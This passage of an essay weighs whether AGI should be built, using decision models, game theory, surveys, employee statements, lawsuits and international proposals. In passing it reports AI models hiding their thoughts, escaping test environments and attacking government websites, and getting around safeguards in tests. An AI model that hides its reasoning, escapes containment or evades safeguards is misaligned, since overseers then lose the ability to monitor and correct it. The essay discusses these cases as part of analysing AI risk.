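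He admits that his evidence is only suggestive, and he doesn't want to prohibit AGI. He wants the people who would build it, rather than its critics, to bear the burden of proof on whether the risks are manageable. That demand is reasonable even for someone who rejects his account of evolution. But people already have general intelligence and the dangers that come with it. Before using his argument against AGI, we would need to know whether AGI would add to those dangers or help to control them.

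### A toy calculation

Much of the disagreement about timing comes down to one comparison. A delay of T years is worthwhile if

fall in probability of disaster × loss from disaster > T × yearly cost of delay

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a disaster would cause 1,000 units of harm and each year of delay causes 2, so a ten-year delay causes 20. If the delay lowers the probability of disaster by 5 percentage points, it prevents an expected 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units of harm, and waiting is better. If it lowers the probability by only 1 point, it prevents 10, and building now is better. At 2 points, the two options are equally good.

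| Assumption | Saved by waiting ten years | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls by 5 points | 50 | 20 | Wait |
| Risk falls by 1 point | 10 | 20 | Build now |
| Risk falls by 1 point, but future generations make the loss 100 times larger | 1,000 | 20 | Wait |
| Risk falls by 5 points, but harm to the old and sick counts three times as much | 50 | 60 | Build now |
| The pause backfires and risk rises by 1 point | −10 | 20 | Build now |

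The first two rows differ on a factual question, how much safer AI would become in ten years. The next two differ on whose losses count and how much.

About 62 million people die each year, so roughly 620 million would die during a ten-year delay, or nearly 8 percent of everyone alive. If AGI would have saved all of them, and if only deaths among people now alive matter, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by nearly 8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AGI would have saved half of them, a cut of 4 points would be enough.

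Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. In his basic model, the delay that gives people alive today the most remaining years is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of disaster now, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately. With Irving's 50 percent as the starting risk, the formula gives these results:

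| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk still left at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, most people now alive would die before AI became much safer, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. In the second row, the best choice in the model is to launch despite a nearly one in five chance of killing everyone, a result that depends heavily on counting only existing people.

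In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that delaying advanced technology causes an enormous loss, because a huge number of happy people could otherwise have lived sooner. But he concluded that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should put safety ahead of speed. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, even a ten-million-year delay would lose only 1 percent of that future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth as much as avoiding that delay.

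People alive today don't all have the same interests either. Someone who is 85 and ill may have no other chance of a longer life, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off usually favors an earlier launch. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised that a risk of a few percent could so easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is worrying if such people are in charge.

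Bostrom and Irving disagree about when to pause. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after AGI exists, when researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them. He therefore recommends moving quickly toward AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Irving wants to pause now. If he is right that the most capable models are learning to hide their thoughts, researchers may not recognize when Bostrom's pause should begin.

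### Never, not yet, on conditions, or tools instead

People who oppose building AGI now often disagree about what should happen later:

| Position | Who holds it | What could change their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Bryson, for machines to which people would have moral duties | Good evidence that a machine had no moral status |
| Not yet | Yudkowsky and Soares; Irving; Metzinger, for conscious machines | Much better understanding of how to make AI safe, or of machine consciousness |
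| Only under conditions | Häggström; Klotz; Muehlhauser in 2012 | Consent from most people; evidence that the risks are manageable; safety research that is ahead of capabilities |
| Build tools instead | Gebru and Torres; Hendrycks, during an indefinite pause | For Gebru and Torres, a definite purpose that engineers can test |
| Go ahead | Wang, with care; Van Belle; Bostrom, with a short pause near the end | Evidence that the risk is much higher, or that waiting would reduce it a lot |

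Yudkowsky and Soares probably don't belong in the first row, even though they want a ban with no end date. Bostrom notes that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetically engineered geniuses have worked out how to do it safely.

Delaying AGI until it is safe can in practice mean never building it. An essay in Scientific American raises the question of what happens if nobody ever finds a real solution to controlling AI. Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, replied that nothing in the real world is perfect and that a solution only has to be "good enough". Bostrom worries that people would keep postponing the launch even after a good enough solution existed, like a swimmer who stands by cold water and thinks "not today" every day. Supporters of a pause could reduce this danger by stating in advance what evidence would end the pause.

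People who want AI tools but not AGI have to say where tools end, which is hard now that a single model can write software, translate and do research in physics. Hendrycks avoids the problem by drawing the line at the size of the training run. He would stop the largest runs but exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, and he would let companies keep selling access to their existing models while making those models more secure. On the same panel, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The largest runs need huge data centers, which are hard to hide, so enforcing a ban might take much less surveillance than that in the first years. If better methods later allowed people to train dangerous models on ordinary computers, Hodak's objection would be much harder to answer.

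## What researchers and the public answer when asked

None of the large surveys about AI has put all four of Wang's questions to the same people. Pollsters usually ask about AI in general and how fast it is moving, rather than whether anyone should build AGI. The people who answer also differ a lot. Some polls try to represent all voters, while other figures come from researchers who replied to an email or employees who chose to sign a public statement.

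### Whether AGI is coming, and by which route

About half of AI researchers seem to regard AGI as inevitable. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in 92 countries whether they agreed with that claim. Of those who replied, 51 percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent neither agreed nor disagreed.

The team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. It got 4,260 usable answers, about 4 percent of the number invited, and roughly three quarters came from universities and research organizations. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The survey ran in June and July 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

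Because "inevitable" is a stronger word than "possible", someone who disagreed with the claim might think AGI is impossible, or that people could build it but will decide not to. The team also did not define AGI, so two researchers could give the same answer with quite different machines in mind.

Researchers who called AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name extinction or loss of control as their main worry (5 percent, against 1 percent of those who disagreed) and less likely to name hype (2 percent against 10 percent). These differences don't show that expecting AGI causes enthusiasm or fear, since enthusiasm for AI could also lead researchers to expect AGI.

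The most quoted finding about how to reach AGI is that 76 percent of researchers think scaling up current approaches is unlikely to produce it. The figure comes from a report by the scientific society AAAI (2025), which surveyed 475 people. Two thirds were mainly academics, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose robots and other AI with a body. If the share who chose AGI was in that range, the 76 percent is a share of between 150 and 260 people. The ethics results seem to come from about 160 people, because several of the percentages, such as 58.75 and 49.38, fit a group of exactly that size.

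Even with 150 people, random error would be only about 7 percentage points. The survey's age is a bigger problem, because AAAI published the results in March 2025, well before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It is also hard to know what would prove the majority wrong, since a language model that works for days and has a proof checker test every line could count as a scaled-up version of the approaches of 2025 or as a new approach. In the same survey, 62 percent of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the methods needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Some of them might see Claude's use of Lean as confirmation.

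Conitzer, who was on the panel that wrote AAAI's report, gave a more recent impression in November 2026. He finds academics still fairly cautious about predictions, because the field once lost its reputation by promising too much. But he thinks it has become very hard to find concrete tasks that AI researchers are confident AI won't be able to do in the near future. Some tell him AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, but they "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". This is one professor's impression, but it suggests AAAI might get a different result if it repeated the survey today.

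### How worried researchers are

AI researchers were much more optimistic about AI than the public, at least in 2024. In the University College London survey, 54 percent of researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, and 33 percent saw equal amounts (Tech Brew, 2025). Only 9 percent saw more risks than benefits, compared with 28 percent of the UK public in a 2023 government survey.

A question about the balance of risks and benefits can hide the fact that some people see both as high. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

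The University College London team also asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3 percent named extinction or a similar catastrophe. More named malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and job losses (7 percent). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

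The 3 percent is weaker support for this than it seems. The team put worries about controlling AI, about superintelligent or sentient systems and about human disempowerment into separate categories, and adding them would bring the total to as much as 10 percent. More importantly, each person could name only one main worry, so the 3 percent leaves out people who shared this worry but were more worried about something else.

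Researchers who had to give a probability sounded more alarmed. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similar at 5 percent. The median forecasts of 2047 and 2116 come from the same survey. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treated researchers as experts who could predict the future, and that an organization focused on existential risk ran it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also warned that the survey may have been biased toward alarm.

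AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result by noting that the organization asked every respondent about such outcomes in two ways, using four versions of the question in all. Three versions had a median answer of 5 percent, and the fourth had a median of 10 percent. This is good evidence against the objection that one odd wording produced the number, but weaker evidence against the objection that asking people for the probability of a disaster makes them take it more seriously. The two surveys are still compatible, because a researcher can see a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and worry more about misinformation this year.

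In another study, described by MIT Sloan, 272 experts rated AI's catastrophic risks far above the usual thresholds for tolerable risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts see the group's answers and can revise their own, so some of the agreement may come from the method.

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reported that most national security experts in its survey put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe "at or above" what they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. Someone whose estimate is exactly at their limit would still accept the risk, so the combined figure doesn't show how many would refuse it. The institute had support from the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The sample was also small, with 111 respondents (*What 111 National Security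 Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*), most of whom expected AGI-like systems within a few years.

### Whether researchers want to slow down

TechSpot reports that 77 percent of participants in the AAAI survey prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23 percent preferred to pursue AGI directly. But 70 percent disagreed that AGI research should stop until full safety mechanisms were in place. These answers are consistent, because a person can give AGI a lower priority without wanting to halt research on it.

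The survey also asked what should happen if private organizations develop AGI. According to TechSpot, 82 percent thought it should be publicly owned, while The Decoder describes the same 82 percent as wanting public control. A government can control a private company through regulation, as it does with banks, without owning any of it. Public ownership would be a far more radical change for companies whose investors expect to profit from AGI.

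*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This does not show that researchers have reversed their position since the AAAI survey, although the results seem to conflict. Different people answered a different question, and someone who wants to slow development may still oppose a halt. The combined figure also includes people who want somewhat longer safety tests and people who want to close the largest data centers.

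The informal online poll *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* separated these options. About 30 members of a forum where many people worry about AI rated a list of policies. They most strongly supported pausing now if the whole world paused, but showed almost no support for pausing unilaterally. They strongly opposed never building AGI. These volunteers can't represent anyone else, but their answers differed in ways that a single question about "slowing or stopping" would miss.

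### What company employees have signed

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on technical methods and forms of governance that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say society may need the option to buy time, but every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Fortune (2026), one of the signatories' main concerns is recursive self-improvement by AI systems with goals that their developers didn't intend.

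In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories on July 28. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By mid-September the total had risen to 1,386.

The signatories include senior leaders such as Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Jan Leike and Ben Mann, who proposed the Economic Turing Test, also signed. The list also includes recruiters and salespeople, so the total isn't a count of researchers.

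The statement is easy to overinterpret. Signers did not ask their own companies to stop, and someone who wants AGI as soon as possible could sign it as a precaution. One signatory commented that the plan would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. A petition also doesn't count the people who disagree. Google employs well over 100,000 people, most of whom don't work on frontier models, so its 191 signatures don't show what share of the relevant staff agree.

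Still, the statement is good evidence that concern about the pace of AI is common among people who build it. Two years earlier, industry researchers in the University College London survey were more likely than academics to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. That survey covered all kinds of firms, so the contrast may reflect differences between researchers at frontier companies and those elsewhere in industry as much as a change in opinion.

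Jacob Coxon signed the statement while working at Anthropic and later resigned. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits the resignation with drawing attention to AI safety. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported that an Anthropic researcher, evidently Coxon, had quit, warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of rushing toward superintelligence.

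Giving up a well-paid job is stronger evidence of a person's conviction than signing a statement. But it is weak evidence of what colleagues think, because the news rarely covers people who are content with their work and stay. Some people who share Coxon's fears may also stay because they believe they can do more about safety from inside.

### The AGI Society community

The main evidence for the AGI Society community is Wang's impression in 2007 that most researchers answer yes to both the possibility and permission questions. He knows the community well, but he didn't count answers, and his remark predates both the community's first full conference and the rise of LLMs. There is also a selection effect, because someone who thinks nobody should build AGI has little reason to spend a career designing it.

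In 2017, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, surveyed 45 AGI projects rather than individual researchers. The survey extended well beyond the AGI Society, to large companies such as Google. The projects' stated goals were mostly either to benefit humanity or to advance knowledge. Such statements are a limited guide to motives, because projects write them partly for funders and recruits.

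### What the public thinks

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was moving too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that the concern crosses party lines.

The question was about AI, which many people would take to include narrow systems. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he fears losing his job to self-driving trucks. A truck that can only drive isn't an AGI, so a ban on AGI might not protect his job.

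About eight in ten adults in the same poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents rated each aim separately and could call all of them important, so the answers show which aims are most popular but not how much innovation people would give up for more control.

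The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. With that many respondents, random error is only about 3 percentage points. But an off switch is hard to oppose when no drawback is mentioned, and support might fall if respondents were told that guaranteeing one could require years of delay.

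Two polls from September 2026 show how much answers can depend on the question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal in Congress by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and pause AI development until safeguards exist. According to Common Dreams, 68 percent supported it.

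Many people may see a pause that ends once safeguards exist as a way of slowing down, so the results may be compatible even though they look contradictory. The second poll also asked about two policies in one question. Someone who liked the pause but had doubts about the ban had to accept or reject both, so the 68 percent may overstate support for the ban alone.

### The answers side by side

A dash means that none of the surveys, polls and statements described above covers the question for that group.

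| Question | AI researchers | Frontier company employees | AGI Society community | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is AGI? | – | – | – | – |
| Is AGI possible or inevitable? | 51% call it inevitable, 24% disagree (2024) | – | Most think it is possible (Wang's impression, 2007) | – |
| Will scaling current approaches produce it? | 76% think it unlikely (published 2025) | – | – | – |
| Should AGI be the priority? | 23% yes; 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit first (published 2025) | – | – | – |
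| Who should own it? | 82% want public ownership if private bodies develop it (published 2025) | – | – | – |
| Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 9% yes (2024) | – | – | UK: 28% yes (2023) |
| Should AI development slow down or stop? | 70% oppose halting AGI research until safety mechanisms exist (published 2025); over half favor slowing or stopping frontier development (2026) | 1,386 want tools that would make slowing down possible (2026) | – | US: 64% think AI is developing too fast (2026) |
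| Should anyone build AGI? | – | – | Most say yes (Wang's impression, 2007) | US: 68% back a pause on AI and a ban on superintelligence (2026) |

The gaps in the evidence are largest for company employees, although the 25 interviews on automated research give some idea of what they expect. Researchers have told pollsters a lot about whether to slow down, but not whether they think anyone should build AGI at all. Forecasters' views on dates are better documented. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists and successful forecasters that answered questions about timelines in April and May 2026.

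The empty first row makes all the others harder to interpret, because nobody knows which machine the respondents had in mind. Pollsters could fix this fairly cheaply by giving each person one of several definitions at random, such as Wang's or the one in OpenAI's charter, and then asking whether such a machine is possible, how people might build it and whether they should. If support for building it changed sharply with the definition, much of the apparent disagreement about AGI would turn out to be about what the term means.

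## Why the question of whether to build is treated differently

In his 2022 lecture, Wang worded the permission question as "Why should we build AGI?", which assumes that we should. In 2026, lawyers asked a California court to stop five companies from building it, but nobody has asked a court to rule on whether AIXI is a good definition of intelligence. There are six main reasons for treating the permission question differently from the other three, some much better than others.

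### Facts and values

The philosopher David Hume observed that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. Suppose everyone agreed that AGI had a 2 percent chance of killing all of us and would otherwise cure most diseases. One person might still think nobody has the right to take that risk with other people's lives, while another might think it would be wrong to let the sick die. By contrast, a working AGI would settle whether AGI is possible and show at least one way to reach it.

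This contrast is weaker for the definition question, because no experiment can decide what "AGI" should mean either. Definitions also involve value judgments. Klotz calls judging a system intelligent a "thick evaluation", a term philosophers use for words such as "brave" and "cruel" that describe and judge at once. Whether to build AGI also depends heavily on technical facts. Someone who learned that a new training method made models much safer might change their answer without changing their values.

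The divide between facts and values is therefore one of degree, but a practical difference remains. Wang and Hutter have used different definitions of intelligence for years without either having to abandon his own, but people who disagree about whether to build AGI can't all get the outcome they want, because AGI will either exist or not.

### Expertise and authority

An engineer can tell whether a dam will hold, but that doesn't entitle her to decide whether to flood a valley where other people live. AI researchers are in a similar position, except that the decision to build AGI affects far more people. The University College London survey was sent to about 100,000 researchers, and for each of them there are more than 80,000 other people in the world.

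Some company leaders seem to accept this. In September 2026, the heads of major AI firms asked the United Nations to regulate their technology, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Dario Amodei told the meeting that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if managed poorly. But the companies can go ahead until somebody makes the rules, so they have not yet given up the decision.

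The public has a stronger claim to decide whether to build AGI than it had with the smartphone, because people couldn't opt out of an extinction caused by AGI. Few people think the smartphone's inventors needed a vote, even though they changed billions of lives, and people could decline to buy one, at least at first. The public's claim covers machines that could endanger everyone or replace most workers, but not NARS, whose developers need nobody's permission. Expertise still matters, because the people who have the right to decide need good estimates of the risk.

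### When starting is a Prisoner's Dilemma

Whether to build AGI might depend on what one's rivals do, unlike whether it is possible. At an AI safety event in October 2026, some participants described recursive self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Other participants thought the description was wrong, so Conitzer worked out when it applies.

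His game has two players, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives the starter a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players. When both start, each gets 1 − 2r, assuming their risks are additive. When only one starts, the starter gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. When neither starts, both get 0.

| r | Do the risks add up? | Both start | Only one starts (starter, other) | What kind of game it is |
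|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 each | 3/4, −1/4 | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 each | 1/4, −3/4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | Neither starts |
| 3/2 | No | −1/2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | Stag Hunt |

When the two players' risks add together, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other player does, so a selfish player starts if r is less than 1. If 2r is greater than 1, both players are worse off when both start than when neither does. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Above 1, starting hurts the starter more than it helps, and a player who understood this would hold back even without an agreement.

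The risks of separate attempts might not add together, because recursive self-improvement might always end in disaster or never do so, and nobody knows which. A second attempt would then add no danger, and the game would never be a Prisoner's Dilemma. If r is less than 1, both players gain when both start. If r is greater than 1, the game is a Stag Hunt, in which each player wants to start if the other starts and to hold back otherwise.

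Conitzer illustrates this with two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles and the house is flammable, it will burn down whatever the other does, so the other might as well enjoy some too. He thinks tenants could get into this absurd situation gradually, by starting with tiny candles and keeping the habit when only large ones were available. Similarly, AI developers are used to everyone pushing ahead.

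He suspects the truth lies between the two versions. If a second attempt adds half as much risk as the first, the same reasoning gives a Prisoner's Dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt for r between 1 and 2. If r is above 2, neither player should start.

The type of game affects which agreement would work. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side has a reason to cheat, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties. In a Stag Hunt, each side only needs good evidence that the other is holding back. If r is above 1 and the risks add up, convincing both sides of the danger would be enough. People who argue that others will build AGI anyway often talk as if they were in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Conitzer thinks their argument sounds closer to a Stag Hunt. If so, it supports coordinating at least as much as building.

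The model assumes that both players agree on r. In reality one company may believe that r is 1/4 while its rival believes it is 3/2, and the optimist will start regardless of what the pessimist does. Conitzer doesn't think anyone understands the risks well enough to estimate r.

### The most optimistic group decides

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the "unilateralist's curse", a problem that arises even when everyone means well. Suppose building AGI would be a mistake, and each of ten groups independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to build it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent. To bring that below 10 percent, each group's chance of error would have to fall to about 1 percent.

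The groups' errors probably aren't independent, because their researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 10 percent. The real figure is probably between that and the figure for independent errors.

Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem. If building AGI were a good idea and each of ten independent groups had a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one would block it would also be 65 percent. Under a majority vote, six or more groups would have to make that mistake, and the chance of that is about one in 7,000. But a vote helps only if the groups that lose obey the result, and no one can currently force them to.

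If one research group in ten adopts a bad definition of AGI or a hopeless route to it, the other nine lose very little. But the outcome of deciding whether to build AGI depends on other people's choices, which is probably the best reason for treating that question differently.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A researcher can replace a bad definition of AGI, and a company that chooses the wrong route to it loses money. Engineers usually learn from failures, and aircraft became safer partly because investigators studied crashes. But if a decision to build AGI led to human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

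Many possible mistakes with AGI would be less final than human extinction. Governments could respond to mass unemployment after it happened, for example, though perhaps not well. Waiting can also do permanent harm, because people who would have lived longer with AGI's help will die in the meantime. But a society that has waited too long can still change its mind, which is impossible after extinction.

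Developers can try to replace one large gamble with many small ones. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew, and that companies would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold.

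Small steps help if problems appear while people can still correct them. Conitzer points out that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he isn't sure that researchers had clearly anticipated them. So far, people have noticed such failures and survived them, which is how step-by-step testing is supposed to work. But if nobody predicted these failures, it is hard to be confident that the next one will be small. Step-by-step testing therefore reduces this difference but doesn't remove it for systems that people might be unable to switch off.

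### Who stays in the field

Conitzer's working group at the October event had to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One member couldn't imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The final list therefore came only from people who thought some conditions might be enough, although Conitzer reports they were all skeptical too.

Opposition within a whole field can also appear to fall because opponents leave. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers think nobody should build AGI. If 20 of them leave and everyone else stays, only 10 of the remaining 80 are opposed. A survey would show that opposition had fallen from 30 to 12.5 percent, though nobody had changed their mind. Those who stay also have salaries, shares and reputations that depend on the work continuing.

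AGI researchers are self-selected for their views on whether AGI is possible as well as on whether it should be built. Wang says that "obviously" all of them believe AGI can be achieved, and people who think it is impossible have little reason to join them. If the researchers are wrong about what is possible, their projects will keep failing, and those failures can correct their bias, but no experiment will correct a bias about whether building AGI is right.

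Critics have interests too. Some safety organizations raise money by warning of disaster, and authors sell books about it. And people sometimes act against their own interests, as Jacob Coxon did by resigning from Anthropic. So the composition of the field is a good reason to give its answer less weight, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

### Whether to ask last

In the IIIM essay, Wang advises against worrying about building AGI until somebody knows how, which makes some sense. If people had tried to regulate AI in 1960, they would have had little idea which systems to worry about.

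The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that computers should not do certain jobs, such as judging criminal cases or treating psychiatric patients, even if they can. He thought these jobs require a kind of understanding and respect that only another human being can offer. A decade earlier, he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, often by turning what people typed into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in the program and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy.

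If Weizenbaum is right, people can partly answer whether AGI should be built without knowing how to reach it. But his claim is about which tasks to give machines, not directly about which machines to build. Someone could accept it and still build AGI, as long as they didn't use it in courtrooms.

That separation may be hard to maintain. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding whether to grant bail to a defendant whom a computer has labeled "high-risk". The judge formally makes the decision but may rarely dare to disagree with the label. Conitzer expects people to find it even harder to overrule a machine that can argue better than they can.

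Another objection to leaving the question of whether to build AGI until last is that people find it hard to give up a way of building something once they know it. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, said in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. By then, investors expect a return, and rival companies or countries know that it can be done.

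Researchers therefore chose to put the question of whether to build AGI last, though nothing about the question requires that order. The choice was understandable in 2007, but it is much harder to defend now that companies are spending huge sums on a route that many of them expect to work. Wang's own condition also counts against putting the question off in his case, since he has believed for years that he knows a plausible route to his kind of AGI.

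### Two precedents from biology

In 1973 biologists found a practical way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. The next year, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments because they might create dangerous microbes. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the danger came to seem smaller.

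Asilomar shows that scientists can pause research even after they know how to do it, but it was an easier case than AGI. Fairly few laboratories could do the experiments, and many depended on public money, so funders could enforce the rules. No giant company's future depended on the results. Biologists could also work with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, whereas AI models have already escaped from test environments and attacked government websites.

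The scientists at Asilomar mostly discussed how to do the research safely, and largely among themselves. Not everyone accepted this, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary halt on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT.

AI researchers met at the same place in February 2009. The scientific society AAAI had set up a panel, made up almost entirely of AI researchers, on the long-term future of AI. Its tasks included examining fears about loss of human control and considering whether researchers needed guidelines. Unlike the biologists, the AI researchers had not paused any work beforehand, and no system at the time made a pause urgent.

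The more recent precedent is mirror life. Many of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins mostly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse all of these forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to make a mirror bacterium themselves, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They thought nobody could make one for at least a decade, and they recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

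These scientists asked whether mirror cells should be built before anyone fully knew how to build one, which Wang considers unnecessary. It was also relatively easy for them to answer no, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without making a living mirror cell, and no industry depends on such cells. The forbidden step is fairly clear too, because a mirror cell either grows and divides or it doesn't. A company that gave up AGI might lose enormous profits, and it would have no equally clear sign of where to stop.

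### The decision reaches the courts

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair competition and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. They also say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat.

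According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing AGI or superintelligence. A judge who banned AGI development would have to define AGI so that the companies knew how to comply. What AGI is would then be a legal question, and large sums of money would depend on the answer. The judge would also have to decide the case under existing law, which is a narrower question than whether AGI would be good for the world. No court had ruled on the complaint when Bot Mutiny described it on November 13.

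States have also gone to court. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the request was still pending in November. It also reports that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Eight other states want an order against self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that, so such an order could amount to a ban.

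These cases use the companies' own words against them. The nonprofits cite warnings from Amodei, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026) notes that Florida's request also uses OpenAI's safety warnings as evidence. It seems fair to hold companies to what they say about danger. But if companies lose lawsuits because of honest warnings, their lawyers will advise against giving such warnings, and everyone else will know less about the risks.

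### Proposals for international limits

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions AI systems that had got around the safeguards in their tests, but also praises AI's potential to improve lives. In November, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) described "building advanced artificial intelligence" safely as a shared interest. Like Wang's lecture, the declaration assumes that people should build it.

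Others want governments to ban development. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes Senator Sanders's bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should not wait for another warning shot. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, goes further, proposing ways to prevent AGI itself, which he says is not inevitable.

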